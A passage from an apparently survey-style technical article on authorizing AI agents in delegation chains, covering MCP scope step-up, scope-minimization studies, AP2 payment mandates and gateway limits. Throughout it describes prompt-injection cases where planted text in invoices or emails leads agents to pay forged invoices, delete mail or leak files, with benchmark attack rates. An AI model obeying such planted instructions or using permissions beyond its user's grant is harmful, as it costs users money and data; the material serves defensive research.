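These results are good evidence for checking tool calls outside the model, but they provide little evidence about delegation chains because both benchmarks test single agents. Much of the protection probably comes from a separate rule that rejects a sensitive argument, such as a payee, if it appears only in untrusted material. The researchers wrote the policies knowing the tools and user tasks, though they finalized them before the tests and did not target particular attacks. They ran each setting only once.

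The direct evidence on delegation is much more limited. In two controlled scenarios, *AgentCap* rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Nine attempts are too few to rule out subtle mistakes, though they can reveal obvious ones.

The timing results are more useful for judging whether chains are practical. Over 10,000 repetitions, the median time was 79.9 microseconds to verify a single token and 151.4 microseconds for a three-level chain. As with Ibrahim and Li's graph checks, these times are negligible compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action. Sending the tokens and keeping revocation records up to date probably take much longer.

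## Choosing and extending the scope for a task

A subset rule only limits a child token to what its parent allows, so a chain of tokens can pass every subset check even if its root token allows far more than the task requires. Somebody still has to decide how much the parent should allow and what happens if that is too little. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules cover part of this for agents that reach their tools through the protocol.

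### The first scopes a client requests

The Model Context Protocol's revision of July 28, 2026 treats a tool server as an OAuth resource server and the agent's software as its client. Authorization is optional, and these rules apply to servers that use it over HTTP.

When a client first contacts such a server without a token, the server responds with error 401 and should name the scopes the request needs. The client should then request those scopes. If the server names none, the client should request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list the server publishes. If the server doesn't publish that list, the client leaves the scope out of its request.

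The fallback is safe only if the list is short. Under the protocol, `scopes_supported` is meant to contain the minimum for basic functions, and clients request anything else later. But a developer could easily take the name to mean every scope the server accepts. Suppose Ana's company puts one tool server in front of both its file store and its payment service, and the server lists `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` and `payments:create`. If the server's first response doesn't specify a scope, an orchestrator that only needs to open a report will ask Ana for permission to delete files and make payments.

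### A refusal and a step-up

Now suppose the server does name `files:read`, and Ana approves it. The orchestrator reads an invoice and tries to pay it, and the server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="payments:create",
  resource_metadata="https://tools.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client can respond with a step-up, which means asking for a wider scope during the work:

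1. It reads the missing scope, `payments:create`, from the refusal.
2. It adds this to the scopes it has requested before, which gives `files:read payments:create`.
3. It sends Ana to the authorization server to approve the combined request.
4. It retries the payment with the new token, and gives up after a few failures.

A client that acts for a user should attempt the step-up, while one that acts under its own identity may stop. If an operation needs several scopes, the server should list them all in one refusal. Otherwise Ana might have to approve the same payment twice.

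No subset check can approve a step-up, because the old permission doesn't cover the new one. The additional authority has to come from Ana or from her company's policy. If a helper such as the reader ran its own step-up after a refusal, Ana might approve a token that the orchestrator's permission doesn't cover, and the reader would hold it outside the delegation chain. It would be safer for the reader to report the refusal to the orchestrator.

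Before refusing a request, a server must check whether the agent has a broader scope that implies the one required. Otherwise, the server would interrupt Ana to ask for a permission the agent already has.

### Why clients keep their earlier scopes

If S₀ is the first set of scopes and Cₖ is the set named in the k-th refusal, then after k step-ups the client requests

Sₖ = S₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ

This set can only grow. Suppose the orchestrator reads the invoices, pays them and then saves a summary:

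| Step | Scope it needs | Scopes the client requests |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Pay them | `payments:create` | `files:read`, `payments:create` |
| Save a summary | `files:write` | `files:read`, `payments:create`, `files:write` |

The orchestrator can still make payments while it saves the summary. If it opens a file with a planted instruction at that point, the attacker can use the payment permission, which the task no longer needs.

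A test described in Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* shows the practical reason for the rule. The test connected the protocol's official TypeScript client to a tool server from the software company WunderGraph. The client had `employees:read` and tried to change an employee's record. The server required `employees:write`, and the client requested that scope alone. Its new token could write but not read, so the next read failed and the client swapped the scopes back. This cycle repeated endlessly, opening the approval page in the browser each time.

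Under the protocol at that time, servers were expected to prevent this by repeating the client's existing scopes in each refusal. Soormally objected that OAuth defines the scope in a refusal as what the requested resource needs, and that a server would have to inspect the client's token to report anything more. Under the proposed remedy, servers would list the scopes needed for the operation, and clients would remember the scopes they had already requested.

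The July revision follows this division of work. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) links the clarification to long-running tasks, which may need more permissions as new information comes in. The revision also removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*), so there is no end of session at which a client could be expected to give its scopes back.

Soormally's loop shows that a client must keep its permission to read when it gains permission to write, but not that one token has to carry both. The client could keep a separate token for each and send only the one the operation needs. A leaked token would then be less useful to a thief, although a manipulated agent could still use both tokens unless its software withheld one.

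Another problem is that the step-up procedure, as worded, includes in the union the scopes that the client previously *requested*, whether or not the owner granted them. If Ana approved `files:read` but declined `files:delete`, the next step-up would ask her for `files:delete` again. Another passage in the same rules refers to previously granted scopes, which is better because it respects her refusal.

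An agent that accumulates permissions one step at a time can end with a scope as small as careful planning would produce. Xu generated 23,448 workflows from Google's tables and found that accumulation reached the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5% of them. The larger problem with accumulation is that the agent keeps each permission after last using it.

### Giving permissions back

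Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this cost by counting the unnecessary permissions at each step. If Aₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use at step t and Nₜ is the set it needs, the total exposure over n steps is

|A₁ \ N₁| + |A₂ \ N₂| + … + |Aₙ \ Nₙ|

For the orchestrator's three steps, this gives:

| Policy | Read | Pay | Save | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant all three scopes at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
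| Add each scope when needed and keep it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Grant only what the current step needs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each of n steps needs one new permission, the first policy has an exposure of n(n − 1) and the second has half that. Yu and colleagues found the same ratio in 12 workflows they constructed, with averages of 26 and 13. These averages follow from the arithmetic and don't measure how real agents behave. Exposure can also be divided into permissions the agent holds too early and those it holds too long. The second policy eliminates the early exposure but leaves the late exposure unchanged, at an average of 13.

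The researchers also ran a small model, Qwen2 7B, on one simulated email task. After the agent had sent an approved message, it encountered planted instructions to send another to an outside address. It sent the second message in all nine runs in which it kept its permission to send, and in none of the three in which each permission expired after its step. It completed the required steps in every run. A test with one task and one model illustrates the danger but can't show how common it is. The researchers also told the system what each step needed, which a real system would have to work out.

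The protocol's step-up procedure has no step for giving back a scope, but OAuth offers several ways to do it. A client can get a narrower access token through a refresh or a token exchange, and it can revoke its token when the task ends. It can also delete a finished scope from its own record, so that the next union leaves it out. If the agent needs the scope again, Ana has to approve it again. Asking her again is reasonable for `payments:create`, but probably not for `files:read`. The software around the model should control which scopes are dropped, because a manipulated model could keep them all.

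### Deriving a scope from the task

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a user's goal, such as "summarize and send the report", with an authorization envelope, a structured record that limits the operations, objects, recipients, time and number of delegations for a task. Researchers have tried several ways to turn a goal into something closer to an envelope.

The authorization server can compare each requested scope with the task. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) puts a trusted proxy between the user and the agent. The proxy sends the user's original words to the authorization server, so the agent can't misstate the task. If Ana asks only for a review of the accounts and the orchestrator requests `payments:create`, the server can detect the mismatch.

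The researchers tested two ways to make the comparison. In the similarity method, GPT-4o writes a description of the ideal tool for the task, and software checks whether the requested tool is the closest match among those available. In the judgment method, GPT-4o reads the task and the requested tool's description and decides whether the tool suits the task. For the test data, called ASTRA, GPT-4o wrote tasks that need one, two or three tools from 12 public tool servers. The researchers then added requests for wrong tools, most of them from the same server as the right one.

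For tasks that need one tool, the similarity method refused 45% of valid requests, but only 1% of its approvals were wrong. The judgment method refused 1% of valid requests, and 7% of its approvals were wrong. When tasks needed three tools, the judgment method refused 43% of valid requests, and 19% of its approvals were wrong.

A task usually fails if even one of its tools is missing, so the chance of failure grows with each tool it needs. If the three decisions were independent, the chance of refusing at least one needed tool would be 1 − 0.57³, or about 81%. El Helou and colleagues report a combined rate of 78%. The judgment method did better on Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks describe their steps more explicitly, where it refused 14% of valid requests in three-tool tasks. Current models are far ahead of GPT-4o and would probably make fewer mistakes. But if errors were independent,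 even a method that approves 95% of needed tools would block about 14% of three-tool tasks.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the scope from a plan the agent submits, which lists the calls it intends to make. The services' published tables show which scopes allow each call. Each scope is given a weight equal to the number of different calls it allows, and a solver looks for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that allows every call in the plan.

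Suppose `files:read` allows 10 calls and `files:write` allows those and 15 more. The orchestrator plans to read invoices and save a summary. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would give it both scopes, whose call counts add up to 35. The solver chooses `files:write` alone, with a count of 25, because saving requires that scope and it already includes reading.

The researchers also tested five language models on this task, giving them the same tables and plans for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. A model had written the user requests. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70 to 83% of cases, and the open models Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 20 to 34%. The three proprietary models mostly erred by granting too much access and rarely granted too little, except with Outlook. For plans involving several applications,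 GPT-5's scopes allowed on average 1.12 times as many calls as the solver's, Gemini's 1.49 times and Qwen3's 2.19 times.

Developers make the same mistake. The solver found six connectors (links between a chatbot and another service) that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 calls, but its functions needed only 32. Users could therefore grant it permission to change and delete email, although its interface advertised only reading.

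MiniScope's answer is the best one only by its own measure, which ranks a scope as broader if it allows more calls. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events allows more calls than the general scope for reading events, even though it reaches fewer events. For a task that needs only public events, the solver could therefore choose the general scope, which also gives access to private events.

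A task may have no single smallest scope. Xu found that 30 to 33% of tasks generated from Microsoft's tables, and 3.2% of those from Google's, had two or more minimal grants, none of which covered another. For example, an agent that needs to read project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use a scope that allows 286 methods, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that allows 565. The first is better by MiniScope's measure, but a company that fears damage to its data more than disclosure of it would choose the second.

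Xu also asked six frontier models to choose from lists of sufficient grants. They picked a minimal one in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four measures of risk: the number of operations, writes and services, and the amount of administrative power.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) treats choosing permissions for a task as a search problem. A small model converts the user's request and the description of every permission into lists of numbers, and is trained to give similar lists to requests and the permissions that match them. The system grants the k permissions closest to the request, or fewer if the similarity drops sharply before the kth. The search takes less than 20 milliseconds.

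With k set to 10, *CAPMAS* found every necessary permission for 90.9% of requests in ASTRA, which had 1,217 tools in this test, and for 92.3% in XLAM, a dataset with 3,176 tools. It found none of the necessary permissions for 2.1% of ASTRA requests and 3.1% of XLAM requests. GPT-oss-120B, an open model, chose permissions from their descriptions and found all the necessary ones for only 37.4% of ASTRA requests. XLAM's list was too long for it to process. On tools absent from its training data, *CAPMAS* found every necessary permission for 83.5% of ASTRA requests.

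Veski and colleagues report that *CAPMAS* grants 99.5% fewer unnecessary permissions than a system that gives agents everything the user has. This is true, but about three-quarters of the permissions it did grant were unnecessary. No ASTRA task needed more than three, so a limit of ten leaves a lot of room. A lower limit makes the other error more common:

| Most permissions granted (k) | Requests with everything they needed | Granted permissions that were unnecessary |
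|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

### Too much or too little

If a scope is too small, a service refuses a request and the agent can ask for more, but if it is too large, the task goes smoothly and nobody has a reason to check. A system tuned to complete as many tasks as possible will therefore tend to grant too much. This makes the similarity method's 45% refusal rate more reasonable than it seems. If each refusal led only to a short review, a company might accept that rate for payments, but probably not for opening files.

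The tests count tools, permissions or calls without weighing the harm each could do, so an extra permission to list folders counts as much as one to pay suppliers. A better system would set a different threshold for each kind of permission, generous for reading and strict for payments and deletions. All three methods also select tools or named permissions without limiting their arguments. They might correctly select `payments:create` for the payer, but Ana's 500-euro limit would still have to come from her or from a company policy.

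### Newer approaches

If a system chooses the scope after reading untrusted text, an attacker may be able to influence the choice. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that avoids this by predicting what the whole task will require before any text from the code repository or output from a tool is available. The program that runs the agent turns this prediction into a ceiling on authority. When the agent later delegates a subtask, it proposes a grant for the helper, whose authority must derive from the ceiling. A planted instruction can still influence that proposal, but it can't raise the ceiling. However, a prediction made this early may omit a requirement that the agent could only discover by reading the code.

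*From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) trains the delegating model itself to choose narrower scopes. In one example, an agent must decide whether a reported change to a land boundary is justified. It asks one helper to examine satellite images, another to check survey measurements and a third to read the legal definition. The trained model gave each helper only the tools and folders for its own part, and the helpers still completed the task. The untrained model gave out more. This training is useful for an orchestrator like Ana's because it applies to each child token, not only the root. A single example can't show how often the trained model leaves out a permission that a helper needs.

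*Beyond OAuth* goes further and treats the user's task as the authorization. If a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of her balance at one bank to another, the services allow the actions that follow from that request, and no permission remains afterward. This approach suits precise instructions, but "Pay the outstanding bills" doesn't specify the payees or amounts, so a service would still need Ana's limits.

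Even a perfectly minimal scope may be too broad if the agent has chosen a bad plan. Suppose the orchestrator could add up the invoices itself or send them to an outside analysis service. A solver that received only the second plan would correctly conclude that it requires permission to send company files to a stranger. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend comparing plans before permissions. If G is the current grant and A(π) is the authority that plan π requires, the agent should first look for an adequate plan with

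A(π) ⊆ G

and request more only if it finds none. The same advice would improve step-ups. An agent that receives an "insufficient_scope" refusal should check whether it can finish the job another way before it interrupts the owner.

### Permission prompts

Products differ in how often they prompt the user for permission. According to Zhu and colleagues, as of late 2025 Claude prompted the user before every call to a tool server the user had added, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex did so only before riskier actions. Connectors prompted the user once, during setup. MiniScope prompts the user when a plan needs a new permission, and the user can refuse it or allow it once, for the current session, or always. Session permissions expire when the session ends, which also shrinks the scope.

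Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests with four types of user. MiniScope prompted for confirmation on 18 to 60% of requests, depending on the user. When a language model played a cautious user, MiniScope prompted a quarter as often as a system that required approval for each method separately. The user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped seeing prompts, because the agent already had every permission it used. That agent's authority grows as it would under the union rule and lasts beyond the session.

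These figures estimate how often people would see a prompt. No people took part, so the figures provide no evidence of how carefully anyone would read one. Zhu and colleagues share South's concern that users who face too many requests will approve them automatically, but a simulation with fixed strategies can't test this.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to answer an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then asks the user to approve full access to Gmail, including sending and deleting. The user already expects a request for permission to send, so the mention of deletion is the only sign of the attack. Someone who has approved twenty similar requests that day could easily miss it.

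Improving approval prompts could help more than only reducing their number. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, since several tool calls may carry out one decision. They also want each prompt to show what additional access approval would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. Xu similarly proposes showing the approver the other minimal grants. For the BigQuery task, that would let a person choose between a narrower scope that allows changes to data and a wider one that doesn't.

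### One approval for a whole workflow

The Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes replacing a series of step-ups with one request. The Model Context Protocol has no standard way for a tool's description to state which scopes the tool requires, so clients often learn this only when a request is refused. The draft adds an optional `security` field that lists the required scopes. An agent with a plan can then collect the scopes for all its steps and ask the user once for each authorization domain, which is a group of scopes that a single authority, such as an authorization server, can grant.

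In the draft's example, an agent reads a document, updates it and creates calendar events. It needs `drive.read`, `drive.write` and `calendar.write`. If the service defines `drive.write` as covering `drive.read`, the agent may request only `drive.write` and `calendar.write`.

Besides reducing prompts, this prevents a task from stopping halfway because a permission is missing. But like Song's proposal to request every token in advance, it doesn't cover steps that the agent discovers later, so agents must still be able to handle a refusal with a step-up.

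Jia and Peng acknowledge two risks. A user may approve a long list of scopes without understanding it, so they recommend that the authorization server group the scopes by step. The agent also holds every permission from beginning to end, as under the first policy in the table of Ana's three steps, which has a total exposure of 6. They recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking it when the workflow ends.

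With these exchanges, the orchestrator would have two unnecessary permissions while reading, one while paying and none while saving. The total is three, the same as under the union rule, but the unnecessary permissions are now all ones the orchestrator hasn't used yet. If the orchestrator reads strangers' invoices first, the union rule is safer during that step because the orchestrator can't yet make payments, but if it pays before reading, the exchanges are safer.

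The exchanges help only if the software that runs the agent stops the model from using the earlier access token or a refresh token, since both still carry the broader scope.

The draft also lets an authorization server require separate confirmation for high-risk permissions. Ana could approve both file scopes together at the start and confirm `payments:create` only once the invoices are ready to pay and she can see the suppliers and amounts.

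## What a correct subset check does not prevent

Delegation can be unsafe even when every child permission lies within its parent, contrary to the usual argument for subset rules. If every check in Ana's system is sound, every signature is genuine and nobody has stolen a key, no agent can make a request that Ana's grant doesn't allow. But a subset check compares sets of individual requests, and a request that is harmless by itself can do damage when an agent repeats it, combines it with another or makes it for the wrong reason.

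### Totals

Suppose an orchestrator has a limit of 500 euros per invoice and gives the same limit to each of three payer agents. All three tokens pass the subset check, because every permission covers itself. If each payer then pays one invoice of 500 euros, they spend 1,500 euros in total. A single payer could spend as much by paying three invoices.

Ana could add an 800-euro limit on total spending to her grant. If the orchestrator copies that limit into all three child tokens, each child's scope is still a subset of its parent's, but the payers can spend 2,400 euros between them. Because the limit applies to a series of payments, Zhou and Zhang treat a cumulative policy as a set of permitted histories. An enforcement point can apply such a policy only if it has a record of earlier payments. A chain of tokens can't contain that record, because the agents make the payments after the tokens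 are created.

Suppose the payment service has two servers that check chains offline, and each receives a request for 500 euros. If both accept, the agents have spent 1,000 euros. If a server refuses as a precaution, it will also refuse when the other server has received nothing, blocking a payment that Ana allowed.

The orchestrator could instead divide the total in advance and give the payers 300, 300 and 200 euros. Each token's payments would then have to go to one server, which would keep count of them. The split wastes part of the budget, since no payer could pay a 350-euro invoice even if nobody had spent anything. It also relies on an honest orchestrator, because a server that receives one payer's chain has no access to the other two and can't check whether the orchestrator has handed out 800 euros or 2,400.

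A shared counter solves both problems. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, and each may buy one. They propose reserving part of the limit before each purchase. The system must check what is left and reserve it in one indivisible step, or both agents could see that one item remained and both buy it.

*Bounded Agents* also keeps its counts in a central gateway. In one test with a maximum of two transfers per session, the gateway refused the third. The paper's proof that authority never grows covers a single chain of agents, so a limit applies to the combined payments of agents paying in parallel only if the gateway keeps one count for all of them.

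A counter has to be contacted for every payment, and if a payment request times out, it has to keep the money reserved until somebody finds out whether the payment went through. Ordinary software can retry with the same identifier, which lets the service recognize a duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting a payment of 400 euros into two of 200, and the service then can't use the identifier to match the new requests to the original.

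These drawbacks are probably acceptable for payments, because Niyikiza's rules already require an enforcement point for payments to record the proofs it has accepted with earlier requests. A limit on how many files an agent may read would be harder to justify, because it would add a central record to requests that otherwise don't need one.

### Spending limits in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is an open protocol for purchases by AI agents. If the user won't be present for a purchase, they first sign an open mandate that limits what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, must check the closed mandate against every limit in the open one, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol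 Documentation*.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines three limits that bear on totals:

| Limit | What it restricts | What the verifier must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | Each payment | Nothing |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may pay, and how many times | Earlier uses of the mandate |
| Budget | The sum of all payments | The amount spent so far |

If B is the budget, s the amount spent so far and x the new payment, the verifier accepts the payment only if

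s + x ≤ B

and then adds x to s. With a budget of 800 euros and 500 already spent, it refuses an invoice for 350 euros, although the invoice is below Ana's limit for a single payment.

The specification is inconsistent about units. It expresses payment amounts in cents, so 27999 means 279.99 dollars. The limits of an amount range should also be whole numbers of cents, but the example gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget's definition names no unit, and its example is 1000.00. If the program that writes a mandate sets the budget in dollars and the verifier reads it as cents, the verifier will enforce one-hundredth of the intended budget.

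A manipulated agent might also sign several purchases at once under a mandate meant for one. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. Read literally, this rule would also block the second payment under a recurring mandate, because a successful payment produces no rejection. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code, outside the language model, check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. This is a sensible defense against prompt injection, but it fails if an attacker controls the computer running the agent. Credential providers and payment networks may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* does not require them to.

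Version 0.2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope, so it has no standard procedure for Ana's three payers. A shared budget could still work if all their payments used the same open mandate and provider. Implementations may also lag behind the specification. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify* describes a product that records budgets and recurrence limits as evidence but does not yet enforce them.

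### Forbidden combinations

Suppose Ana also lets her agents send email. An agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and send messages to outside addresses can leak the file without making a forbidden request. Giving the two permissions to different agents makes each token narrower but doesn't prevent the leak, since the agent that reads the file can pass the text to the agent that sends email.

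Some combinations of permissions reveal information even if the agent sends no message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant that infers relationships between people from a calendar, location data, email and contacts, although none of these sources contains those relationships.

*Bounded Agents* adds forbidden combinations to the scope itself. A scope consists of the permitted resources R, action types A and data classes D, and a set X of pairs of action types that may not both occur in a session. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope for the child's role:

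(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The permissions can only shrink, and the prohibitions can only accumulate. The gateway also keeps a session history that the model can't alter. If X contains the pair "read" and "send externally", the gateway blocks messages to anyone outside the company once any agent in the session has read a file.

An attacker can get around a rule that forbids a pair of actions by adding a step between them. For example, the attacker could have the agent read a file, write its contents to another file and then send an internal message. The system therefore also supports rules that forbid longer sequences.

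The paper proves that no permitted series of actions can lead to a forbidden outcome. If the outcome requires a pair of actions in X, the gateway records the first and refuses the second. The proof assumes that X contains a necessary pair for every forbidden outcome, that the gateway handles requests one at a time, and that X stays the same during the session.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet, because people have to write the list. The list for an office suite with 32 tools contained seven pairs and eight longer sequences. Removing one pair from the list for the InjecAgent benchmark raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

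| Test | Successful attacks without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

These tests assume that the attacker has already taken control of the model. On AgentDojo, for example, the researcher inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The figures in the middle column are therefore a baseline for measuring what the gateway stops when a model obeys planted instructions. They don't show how often real models obey them.

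In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks that agents completed under attack fell by 8.6 percentage points when the researcher simulated a person who approved sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused all such actions. Completion of banking tasks fell from 68.8% to 58.8% even with approvals, while travel tasks were almost unaffected.

The benchmark does not show that a gateway needs to remember the session's history. Progent checks each tool call against a policy. In a matched comparison using manually written policies, it also stopped every attack, and its agents completed slightly more tasks. The main argument for tracking combinations of actions is that rules for single calls cannot fully prevent leaks if the task needs both actions.

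That situation is also difficult for *Bounded Agents*. If Ana asks her agents to email the third-quarter report to an auditor, the task requires reading and sending, which are a forbidden pair. The session's declared purpose can override that rule, but the rule then no longer protects any other file the agents may open. The history also ends with the session, so an agent can read a file in one session and send its contents in the next. The paper's tests include this attack, and the system allows it.

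Tracking the data is more precise. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, a system whose interpreter records which values each result depends on and checks the policy before a tool receives them. It could let the report go to the auditor and still stop the payroll file. But the system needs correct labels for its sources and has to follow the data through every tool.

### Resources that appear after the grant

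Suppose Ana lets the orchestrator rent a small server for up to 20 euros to convert scanned invoices. The provider delivers the server with a credential that can administer the company's whole cloud account. The price, provider and time are within her grant. The new credential isn't derived from any token in the chain, so no subset check compares it with her grant.

Zhu and Wang (2026) give a similar example in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* and argue that no check on the transaction can close this gap. Two purchases can have identical records of the order, payment and delivery but return credentials with different powers. A check that uses only those records has to accept both or refuse both.

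A spending limit also doesn't stop an agent from acquiring free resources. In another of their examples, an agent allowed to add only one worker signs up for four free ones under different names. Refunds can also be a problem if the system tracks only money, because a refund restores the budget while the agent keeps the credential it bought.

Zhu and Wang propose to treat the arrival of a resource as a separate authorization decision:

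1. The system authorizes the purchase and reserves any money it needs.
2. A broker, which is a program between the agent and the provider, receives the new resource and keeps it in quarantine.
3. The broker finds out from the provider's own records what the resource can do.
4. It checks those powers, together with everything the agents already hold, against the limits of the task.
5. If they fit, the agent receives a reference to the resource, never the credential itself. The broker checks each later use again.

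The fourth step can enforce rules about combinations of permissions. For instance, a rule may let an agent hold permission to read sensitive data or permission to publish, but not both. In Ana's case, the broker would keep the administrator's credential in quarantine, and the orchestrator would have to ask for a server without it.

The evaluation tests whether the program follows its own rules. Across five kinds of resource, the program accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 further cases, the researchers connected tool calls to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones produced an unauthorized request to start a container. The researchers chose all these cases themselves, so the results are little evidence of how the program would handle resources whose powers nobody has described.

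Describing the resources is also the main burden. Someone must write a profile for each kind of resource, and the provider must supply reliable evidence of its powers. An audit of five existing sources, divided into 32 units, found that none alone contained all the information required for the decision. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the resource stays in quarantine. The broker also has to handle every purchase and every later use, which makes it another central service that the agents can't work without.

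### Permission and authority

The reader's token doesn't allow payments, but if the payer settles any invoice the reader describes as checked, the reader can cause a payment by sending a message. The computer scientist Mark Miller uses "permission" for what a program may do directly and "authority" for everything it can bring about, including through other programs. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction for agents. A subset check limits permission, and authority only indirectly.

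The indirect limit holds as long as all the agents act only under Ana's grant. The reader might persuade the payer to pay 200 euros or the orchestrator to pay 500, but it can't obtain a payment that Ana's grant forbids. The limit fails when one of the agents also has permissions from another source. Suppose the company has a mail assistant that can open every employee's mailbox. If the reader asks it to summarize the finance director's messages and the assistant agrees, the reader obtains information that Ana's grant never covered, and the assistant becomes a confused deputy.

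Niyikiza responds that an agent should act only under a token it receives for the current request, never under its own permissions. To get the summary, the reader would have to send a token for the director's mailbox, and it has none. This is a strong defense, but *Authorization Architectures* found no agent framework that enforces such a rule across an entire delegation chain.

The rule also excludes some useful services. A payroll agent might read every salary and report only the average, so callers never see individual salaries. If callers had to supply their own token, they would need permission to read every salary. A company that wants this service must let the payroll agent keep its own permission and must control what the agent may answer.

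Even when every request carries the right token, the information an agent receives can still influence which tokens it issues. The orchestrator relies on the reader's reports to decide which invoices to pay. If the reader reports a forged invoice as genuine, the orchestrator may create a valid token for paying it.

Zhou and Zhang suggest recording which decisions each source may influence. A company directory could supply the address of a recipient Ana has already approved, but a document that asks to copy someone else could not add that person. Limiting a source to short answers isn't enough, because a single "yes" when asked whether a draft may leave the company can release the whole draft. These records are hard to keep accurate when agents summarize, since one sentence in a summary may combine a fact from an invoice with an approval from a manager.

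### Requests that do not serve the task

Suppose the payer receives a forged invoice for 190 euros in the name of a real supplier, with a planted instruction to pay it at once. The payment is within the payer's limit of 200 euros. The payment service receives the same request it would receive for a genuine invoice, so a check of the request alone can't detect the forgery. A model that misreads a genuine invoice can cause the same loss without any attacker.

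Current models resist many planted instructions but not all. *Bounded Agents* cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models complied at rates from 0.5 to 8.5%. It also cites a benchmark on which six frontier models complied in 13 to 43% of cases.

Delegation adds another source of error, because agents summarize a task when they pass it on. Ana might ask the orchestrator to pay the outstanding invoices except those a colleague has disputed. If the orchestrator tells the payer only to "pay the invoices in this folder", the payer will pay the disputed ones too, and its token will allow those payments.

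*Authorization Architectures* describes a related failure. A user asks an orchestrator to summarize invoices, and text in one of them requests a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential of its own, so the payment succeeds. A delegation chain would block the payment if the finance agent could act only under a token derived from the user's grant. The disputed invoices are a harder case because Ana's exception was never written into a token.

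An approved limit can also disappear before the chain begins. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system correctly records this policy but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. A message to Bob would violate what the user approved, but every child of that credential can pass a subset check and still allow the message.

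One proposal is to give each tool a description of the data it may access, the recipients it may contact and the changes it may make, so that software can compare these effects with the approved policy. The software blocks legitimate work if a description lists too much, and misses a violation if the description omits something. People would also have to update the descriptions whenever a tool changes.

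*Bounded Agents* tries to enforce the purpose of a task directly. Whoever starts a session declares its objective, the permitted resources and actions, and any forbidden resources. The gateway then refuses requests that don't match. In the AgentDojo tests, this rule accounts for most of the reduction in destruction and manipulation. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. In Ana's case, a declared purpose of "pay supplier invoices" would not rule out paying a forged invoice.

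To stop the forgery, the declaration would have to list the approved invoices, or Ana would have to confirm each payment. Either option protects her only if someone checks the invoices, which is much of the work she wanted to delegate.

### Records and compensation

If prevention fails, a signed record can help settle who should bear the loss. In AP2, the agent must tell the user how it understands the task before it works alone, and the signed mandates later show what she approved. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes that such records can show what information each participant received but don't help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve.

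The record can even count against the user. If Ana signed a mandate for any supplier invoice of up to 500 euros, the record proves that the forged invoice was within her limits.

American Express plans to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's mistake if a registered agent has sent it the customer's authenticated instructions, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). In October, the company published a framework for recording those instructions, but the framework had no live integrations at the time. Claims may fail if the instructions were subjective, as when a customer asks for the "best" product. The protection is therefore likely to work better for instructions precise enough to check in advance than for those that depend most on an agent's judgment.

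### Threats the token draft leaves to others

Niyikiza's draft on Attenuating Authorization Tokens lists five threats that its tokens do not prevent:

| Threat | What the draft suggests or assumes |
|---|---|
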